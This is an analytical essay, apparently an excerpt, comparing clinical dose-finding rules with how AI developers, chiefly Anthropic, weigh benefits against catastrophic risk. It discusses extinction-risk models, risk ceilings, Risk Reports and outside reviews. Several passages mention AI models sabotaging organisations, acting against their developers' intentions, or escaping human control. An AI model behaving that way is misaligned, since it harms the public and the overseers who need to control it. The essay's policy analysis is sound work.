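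A pause can also backfire if development moves to less careful companies or countries, or if computing power accumulates and makes later progress more abrupt. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, since that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### Delay in a dose-finding rule

EffTox has no counterpart to the choice of waiting to reduce a risk. A dose's true toxicity is unknown but fixed, so investigators can learn about it but can't lower it by waiting. Many of the patients, like those in Matchpoint, also can't wait for treatment. AI developers, by contrast, often face a risk that further work might lower and have customers who can manage without the product for a while.

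To include delay, a protocol has to score plans instead of single steps. The invented office agent again provides an example. With a contour on which a guaranteed benefit makes up for at most a 1% chance of severe harm, the small step scored −0.13, the best of the four options, and the medium step scored −0.30. If six months of safety work halved the medium step's rate of severe harm, from 0.8% to 0.4%, its score would rise to 0.10.

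| Plan for the next three years | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small step throughout | −0.13 |
| Hold for six months, then medium step | 0.04 |
| Small step for six months, then medium step | 0.06 |

Averaging scores over time is reasonable here because the contour is straight, so this gives the same result as averaging the rates of benefit and harm. Comparing only today's options would correctly favor the small step, but it would give the company no reason to do the safety work. The company would still have to check whether that work had succeeded before moving up, because if it achieved nothing, the medium step would be as bad a choice in six months as it is now.

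### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones values AI mainly by how much richer it makes people. In his working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of human extinction, and asks when to switch it off.

The acceptable risk depends on how much a year of life is worth. American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, which is about six times what the average American consumes in a year. If another year of AI carries a 1% risk and raises consumption by 10%, the expected loss is 6% of annual consumption, so continuing is worthwhile at first. As people grow richer, though, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. They should stop when a year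 of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. More generally, they should stop when that multiple equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

How soon people reach this point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

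| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected cost of the first year is 12% of annual consumption, and people should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Jones says that both risk figures are made up. Nobody knows the true risk, and when γ is 1, an error of one percentage point could change the recommended use of AI from 40 years to none.

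The upper limit on wellbeing caps the acceptable risk even if AI makes people infinitely rich. On Jones's scale, life today is worth 6 and death is worth 0. If γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the value of life only to 7. In a single now-or-never gamble, success therefore gains 1 and extinction loses 6, so the highest acceptable risk is one in seven. The next table expresses this result in the same terms as Bostrom's first calculation.

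| What success brings | Gain from success | Loss from extinction | Points of extinction risk accepted per point of success | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 1,360 | 40 | 34 | 97% |
| 60 years of life instead of 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Infinite consumption, γ = 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 14% |
| Infinite consumption, γ = 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.08 | 8% |

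The exchange rate in the first row is about 200 times the one in the third. The two models' results are closer than this suggests, because Jones also finds that large risks can become acceptable if AI lets people live longer. The models differ mostly in what they assume superintelligence would deliver. Someone who expects centuries of healthy life will accept far more risk than someone who expects wealth, and no test of a present-day system can show which expectation is right.

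Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, questions the assumption that economies stop growing without AI. If they would instead grow by 2% a year, the best period of AI use falls in one case from 37 years to 15. Houlden also estimates the effect of a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that produces 30% growth. The pause helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases it does slight harm because it delays the benefits. These results are weak evidence about pausing in general, because the pause is assumed to reduce risk so little.

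### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. One simple way to include them is to aim for humanity's survival instead of the survival of people now alive. Humanity's yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI then replaces the 2.5% yearly death rate in the formula for delay. Suppose this chance is 0.1% and a successful launch would remove it. If safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk at launch is about 0.9%, compared with 19% before. Starting from a 50% risk, the best delay is 38 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom notes that he had already shown in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile on this view.

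Most people probably fall somewhere in between. If those now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, the launch in the same example could wait almost 20 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. This modest concern for the future cuts the accepted risk by two-thirds, because waiting somewhat past the date that is best for existing people lowers their life expectancy only slightly.

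Counting future people can also raise the acceptable risk. Houlden shows that if AI increases the population, the growth rate directly offsets the extinction risk in Jones's model. With γ at 2, an AI that raised the population by 0.5% a year would justify 11 years of use and a total extinction risk of 10%, up from 4%. If it raised the population by 1% a year, there would never be a reason to switch it off. The result depends on counting a new person as full compensation for a dead one, and a team should use it only if it openly accepts that assumption.

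### Consent and unequal shares

The mathematician Olle Häggström's main objection to Bostrom's surgery comparison is that a surgeon asks the patient first (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*). He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people value their lives in the way the model assumes. He guesses that most would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

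A defender of the model could reply that people misjudge their own interests when a question is this strange. Haggstrom anticipates this reply and calls it paternalism, of a kind he won't accept when the chance of killing everyone is high. A better reply is that delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. Someone with a fatal illness might want to take the gamble but be unable to. But medical ethics usually distinguishes exposing people to a new danger from failing to cure them. Investigators need a patient's consent to give an experimental drug but not to withhold one.

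People would also disagree because they have different amounts to lose. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula implies that a person with 10 years left should favour launching once the risk falls to 48%, while a person with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. This argument is persuasive only if they would receive the benefits. His models assume that they would, and he leaves aside how much more the leading country or the developers might gain.

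Averages can hide an extreme version of this problem. According to a footnote in the paper, the probability of catastrophe can represent the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would therefore pass the test, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Anyone who finds this unacceptable believes that something besides average life expectancy should limit the risk.

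### A ceiling that no benefit can buy out

EffTox's separate toxicity limit is one model for such a ceiling. The case for a separate limit is stronger with extinction than with a drug, because nobody can react to the first bad outcome and the people at risk can't withdraw. As in a drug trial, the limit also prevents an optimistic forecast of the benefit from raising the acceptable risk. In the now-or-never calculation, replacing 1,400 years with a million raises the acceptable risk from 97% to 99.996%, although the system is the same.

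Applying a ceiling still requires an estimate of the risk, and an estimate that is ten times too low could allow a risk up to ten times the ceiling. The ceiling avoids only the errors that come from estimating the benefit. A rule-writer can compensate by requiring strong evidence that the risk is below the ceiling, instead of using EffTox's lenient cut-off.

How strict a risk ceiling is depends on the time period as much as the percentage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose example limit on each company's existential risk is 1% a month. At that limit, the risk would accumulate to 11% over a year and 26% over 30 months. To keep the total below 1% over 30 months, the monthly ceiling would have to be about 0.03%.

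Gan asks whether a developer could stay under a risk ceiling close to 1% a month without falling too far behind a rival. In his scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way is 75%, which is the AI Futures Project's judgement rather than a measurement. The developer may finish up to 12 months late, for a total of 30 months.

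Without better safety methods, the monthly risk from the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. If the developer used all its computing power for this research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. If the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, even the full 30 months would be too short, and the developer would have to break either the ceiling or the deadline. A regulator who promises to keep both is relying on a halving time that nobody has measured.

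One plan in the paper puts safety research first and then repeats the full-speed development path, using computing power that has grown in the meantime. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, it reduces the total risk from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not convert one figure into the other, but it is hard to imagine valuing the lost services highly enough to justify the extra 67 percentage points of risk. The scenario leaves open the much harder question of whether anyone should accept the remaining 8%.

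The best argument against a fixed ceiling is that it may be unattainable. If safety work never gets the risk below 2%, a 1% ceiling means never launching superintelligence, and people would go on facing disease and other threats to humanity that it might have reduced. Anyone who wants a ceiling regardless of benefit has to accept that outcome. One compromise is to let a public body revise the ceiling on a fixed schedule, but never in response to a developer's request to launch.

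### Who should choose the numbers

In EffTox, the physician supplies the three contour points and the statistician estimates the probabilities. An AI rule needs the same separation, because a developer that controls both can adjust either one to get the answer it wants. Developers know the most about their systems, but Bostrom points out that some people might want superintelligence early for glory, profit or influence. He also describes a bias toward delay. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait for decades, and so may its successors.

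Governments have a better claim to set the numbers, because citizens in at least some countries can remove them. But a government can't consent on behalf of people abroad, who would die in the same catastrophe. The values therefore have to come from the public in many countries. Governments would then turn those values into a rule, and independent assessors would estimate the risk.

Researchers already measure some of the relevant preferences. The $10 million value of a life in Jones's model comes from economists' estimates of what people will give up to avoid risks of death. The diminishing value of extra years in Bostrom's model comes from studies in which people compared lives of different lengths. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made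 decisions for these patients systematically underestimated this reluctance, which is a good reason to ask the people affected instead of guessing. But people's choices about small personal risks, and hospital patients' choices about their own remaining time, don't show what people would accept when everyone could die at once.

The usual contour questions would work badly in a public survey. They would ask how much extinction risk people would tolerate if the benefit were otherwise certain, which is even further from people's experience than a perfect drug is from a cancer physician's. A survey could instead offer two plans. In one, a company launches today with a 20% risk of extinction. In the other, it launches in ten years with a 7% risk, and roughly one in ten people now alive dies of other causes before then. Varying the numbers would show where people switch plans, and a third option,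 never launching, would show whether they accept either. The interviewer should then tell people what their answers imply and let them change those answers, as statisticians do with physicians.

The survey's designers would also have to decide in advance how to combine the answers. Suppose that 40% of people would accept an extinction risk of up to 0.1%, 30% would accept up to 1%, and 30% would accept up to 50%. The average limit is about 15%, but only 30% of people would accept a risk that high. If a launch needs the consent of two-thirds, the ceiling is 0.1%.

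## How AI developers weigh benefit against risk

Until February 2026, the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, set a limit on catastrophic risk and did not take benefits into account. Under its current policy, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it has not specified how much benefit would justify a given amount of risk.

### A ceiling built from safeguards

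In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and matched each to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. If a model was about to gain one of these capabilities and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause. The policy did not give a number for the acceptable level of risk.

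Anthropic's safeguard requirement resembles EffTox's toxicity limit without the efficacy–toxicity trade-off contour, since no benefit could make up for a missing safeguard. But trial investigators can count toxicities, whereas Anthropic could check only whether its safeguards were in place and relied on judgement to conclude that they made the risk acceptable.

The ceiling also had exceptions, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI commentary by Williams and Freund, traces through the policy's footnotes. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The ceiling therefore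 depended on what competitors did from early on, although many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3, it admitted that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and developers release more powerful models before such studies finish.

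In these unclear cases, Anthropic added the safeguards anyway. This rule is much stricter than EffTox's cut-off. Strictness makes sense for catastrophic harm, but it becomes burdensome when tests can't separate dangerous models from safe ones, because every new model then needs the full safeguards. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

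The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding out whether a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a crossing could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company gained by not declaring one. Trial investigators have less room to avoid a finding of toxicity because they define toxicity in advance.

The other difficulty was that Anthropic doubted any company could meet the higher levels alone, although it had met the safeguards for its third level by itself. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes the highest standard of protection against model theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

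### The rules in version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision.

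Anthropic's procedure lacks most of what a statistician would expect in a trial protocol. It does not define which benefits count, the unit for measuring them, the smallest benefit worth having or how much risk the company would accept for a given gain. Two executives could therefore follow the procedure faithfully, agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite decisions.

Version 3.4 also contains ceilings on risk. In it, Anthropic sets out what every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, including making a strong argument at each threshold. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, a developer should show that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. These recommendations are still ceilings because they do not take benefits into account, but Anthropic no longer promises to stay under them while its competitors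 don't.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Ceiling |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary | Ceiling set by competitors |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Neither |
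| Every case | Explain in a Risk Report whether benefits justify risks | Trade-off with no exchange rate |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The standard is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years' progress in one, and automated research is a plausible cause. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a doubled year's would be equivalent to about 81 times as much.

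The first two commitments in the table don't apply below that standard. Anthropic says it remains free to pause at any time and would strongly consider doing so, but this leaves the decision to the company.

### Benefits in the published Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February was the first under the new policy. It rates four threats in words:

| Threat | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
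|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up too fast | Very low |
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The report lists examples of benefits but does not estimate how much good any of them did. Anthropic gives nonprofit organisations discounts of 70–75%. More than 10,000 scientists had used its software connections for scientific work in the previous four weeks. It has also published safety methods that other developers now use and advised policymakers on AI regulation. In a two-sentence passage weighing risk against benefit, Anthropic concludes that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test", because it keeps the company in a position to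 do potentially beneficial things.

Anthropic asserts and illustrates the benefits but does not estimate them. This may be good enough while the risks are as low as it believes, since one can weigh a substantial benefit against a negligible harm without knowing exactly how much harm a given benefit justifies. Anthropic expects the benefits section to matter more if risks rise. By then, however, it will have a large business that depends on the answer, which makes it a bad time to choose a method for weighing benefits against risks.

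The test also compares everything Anthropic has done with doing nothing, and that comparison is too easy to pass. For the invented office agent, under the contour that tolerates a 2% chance of severe harm when benefit is certain, the large step scores −0.25, while having no agent, and so no benefit or harm, scores −0.67. The large step therefore passes a test against doing nothing, even though the small step, the medium step and holding at the current level all score higher. A scaling rule has to measure the benefit and risk that the next step adds.

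Another problem is that Anthropic's report groups different kinds of benefit together. It lists especially useful deployments, safety practices made cheap enough for others to copy, and better information for governments and the public. The last two mostly reduce the risk from AI, and that reduction can be subtracted from the risk of catastrophe that the company's models add. Other benefits, such as new medicines, require a judgment about how much added risk they justify. Because the report lists all three together, readers cannot tell whether the company is claiming to make the world safer or asking the world to accept more danger in return for something else.

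Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that security workers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. It also states that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. Like the office agent's completed tasks, these figures measure work done, not the benefit that results. Finding a flaw does not by itself prevent an attack, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how many of the flaws people would have found anyway.

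Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. It also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. A news summary on the share-trading site Webull reports that Anthropic still judged that its models passed the societal cost-benefit test.

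That judgement may be correct. But the conclusion stayed the same when the estimated risk rose, and outsiders cannot tell how much further the risk could rise before the conclusion changed. In the office-agent example, anyone can work this out from the contour.

### Risk measured against competitors

Anthropic distinguishes two measures of risk in its February report. Absolute risk is the danger to the world if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Marginal risk is the danger Anthropic's systems add beyond the danger other developers' systems already pose.

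Doctors also judge a treatment's risk against the background risk from the disease. Matchpoint's patients had a disease that would probably kill them within a year, so a fairly toxic treatment was worth considering. That background risk didn't increase when another hospital accepted a toxic dose. But an AI developer's background risk comes from other developers, who can use the same reasoning to justify their own decisions.

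Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and there is a 5% chance each year that an attacker uses one of them to cause a catastrophe. If one developer withdraws its model, the attacker uses another and the chance is still 5%, but if all five withdraw their models, it falls to zero. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero and pass any ceiling on marginal risk. A developer that weighed marginal risk against benefit would also approve its model, even if the benefit were trivial.

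The result is less extreme when each system is dangerous by itself. If each of the five has a separate 2% chance of escaping human control, the total risk is 9.6%, and each developer adds about 1.8 percentage points. All five developers could still proceed under a 2% ceiling on marginal risk.

Version 3.4 includes some protection against this reasoning. Anthropic has to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution is small. If it decides that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is low, it has to describe its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to bring about regulation. When marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's governance, must both approve the report. These rules expose the argument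 to scrutiny, but they don't limit absolute risk.

### Would a lone pause make the world safer?

Anthropic dropped the unconditional ceiling because it believes a pause by one careful developer could backfire. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others.

Whether this is right depends on three quantities. Let a be the risk from the careful developer's own systems if it continues, b the risk from everyone else if it pauses, and r the risk from everyone else if it continues. If the risks are independent, continuing is safer when

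r < (b − a) / (1 − a)

Suppose rivals would pose a 10% risk if a developer paused. If the developer's own systems carry a 1% risk, staying in the race reduces the total risk only if it brings the rivals' risk below 9.1%, which seems possible. If its own systems carry a 5% risk, it has to bring the rivals' risk below 5.3%, almost halving it. The argument for staying in the race therefore gets weaker as the developer's own systems become more dangerous and the decision to continue needs more justification.

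Anthropic has some evidence that it influences other developers. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have built similar bioweapon filters. But a careful company that stays ahead also pushes its rivals to go faster, as Anthropic's chief executive accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety. If he is right that even the best safety practices are badly inadequate, r could be higher than b, and continuing would be worse on both counts.

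A pause could also have some influence. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted collective action. Suppose a pause led rivals to cut their risk from 10% to 8%. For a developer whose own risk is 1%, continuing would then make the total risk lower than pausing only if it brought the rivals' risk below 7.1%.

A company also doesn't necessarily lose all its influence by falling behind. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, along with the company's answers to several of them. The list includes the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei is more moderate in his own essay, where he writes in a footnote that a company can still pull others towards better practices when it isn't leading, but less powerfully. Anthropic's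 case for continuing would be much stronger with an estimate of how much less.

### What the critics and reviewers could check

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have caused an outcry, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would cause the same outcry. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If it had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do, although they complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact.

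Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says it ultimately rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. He adds that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is presumably not safe enough.

His point about changes is the more serious one for a rule that weighs benefit against risk. Statisticians write the contour into the protocol before they see results, so that nobody can redraw it to suit a dose they already favour. Anthropic revised version 3 four times in less than five months, and three of those revisions changed or clarified a capability threshold. It published a record of every change and gave sensible reasons. But the board only has to consult the Trust before approving changes, and doesn't need agreement from the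 Trust or any outside body.

Outside review of the risk estimates has improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers part of the August report and was written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The August *Risk Report* also includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment, but that review is not independent. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting the kind of access employees have and would publish its findings.

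The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The same ambiguity was a problem under the old policy, and access to more data did not resolve it.

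Both reviews deal with risk. Anthropic's list of topics for external reviewers includes the adequacy of the company's information, the quality of its analysis, disagreements, redactions and ways to reduce risk, but it doesn't specifically include checking the benefits. The equivalent in a drug trial would be auditing the toxicity data but accepting the investigators' response data without checking it.

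### Slowing down

Amodei argues that AI developers can change the risk of disaster, so they have to ask how to build AI and how fast, rather than only weigh a fixed risk against the benefits. He is right that comparing today's options leaves out the value of safety work. But once developers have reduced the risk, someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what level of risk would count as unsafe.

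Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposes speed limits, including a waiting period before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is starting with 14. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January at the earliest. It says that no incident prompted the delay, and that the delay freed staff for security work and helped them fix more than 18,000 issues.

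Anthropic can evidently delay at least six weeks without its rivals agreeing to do the same, which is relevant to its argument about pausing alone. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic could pause until the risk is acceptable. The right length for a pause depends on how much risk each extra week removes, which a count of repaired flaws doesn't measure.

The Straits Times also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. METR's comparison is with the pace without AI, whereas version 3.4 defines a highly capable model by a doubling of the overall pace from its earlier level. If progress slowed for other reasons, AI could therefore be doing much of the work without the threshold being crossed. Anthropic made this explicit in its July revision. The choice of comparison helps determine when its commitment to delay while in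 the lead takes effect.

Anthropic may already have activated part of the policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, says the company did so in November, just before its shares began trading.

### Other developers and two decisions by OpenAI

Most of the industry began with limits on risk. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. In their original form, these frameworks require safeguards when a model has a dangerous capability, but they include no step for weighing benefits. As of March 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no frontier company besides Anthropic that gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. They also say the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports appears broadly consistent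 with what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects in developers' safety and security reports.

Without a published explanation, outsiders have to infer the rule from the developer's decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra with the strongest cyber functions restricted and shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

If access is the dose, the Astra release gave a low dose of the most dangerous functions and a higher dose of the rest. The developer could have reached this result by applying a ceiling to each function, without estimating benefit. It could also have reached it by trading benefit against harm, if the cyber functions added much more harm per unit of benefit than the others. A ceiling on the model's capabilities, regardless of safeguards, would not explain the release, because it would have blocked all of it.

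OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks even more like the result of a ceiling on risk, since developers normally expect a newer model to be more useful. But Astra was already available, so shelving the new model gave up only its improvement over Astra. If that improvement was small, OpenAI could also have made the decision by trading off benefit against risk.

A ceiling is the simpler explanation of both decisions, but OpenAI may not have used one. The office agent's company could also choose the same step with or without a ceiling. Outsiders would need to know whether a larger benefit would have changed the decision to tell which rule a developer used. A developer could make this clear by stating, before it tests a model, which results would stop the release regardless of the benefit and which it would weigh against the benefit.
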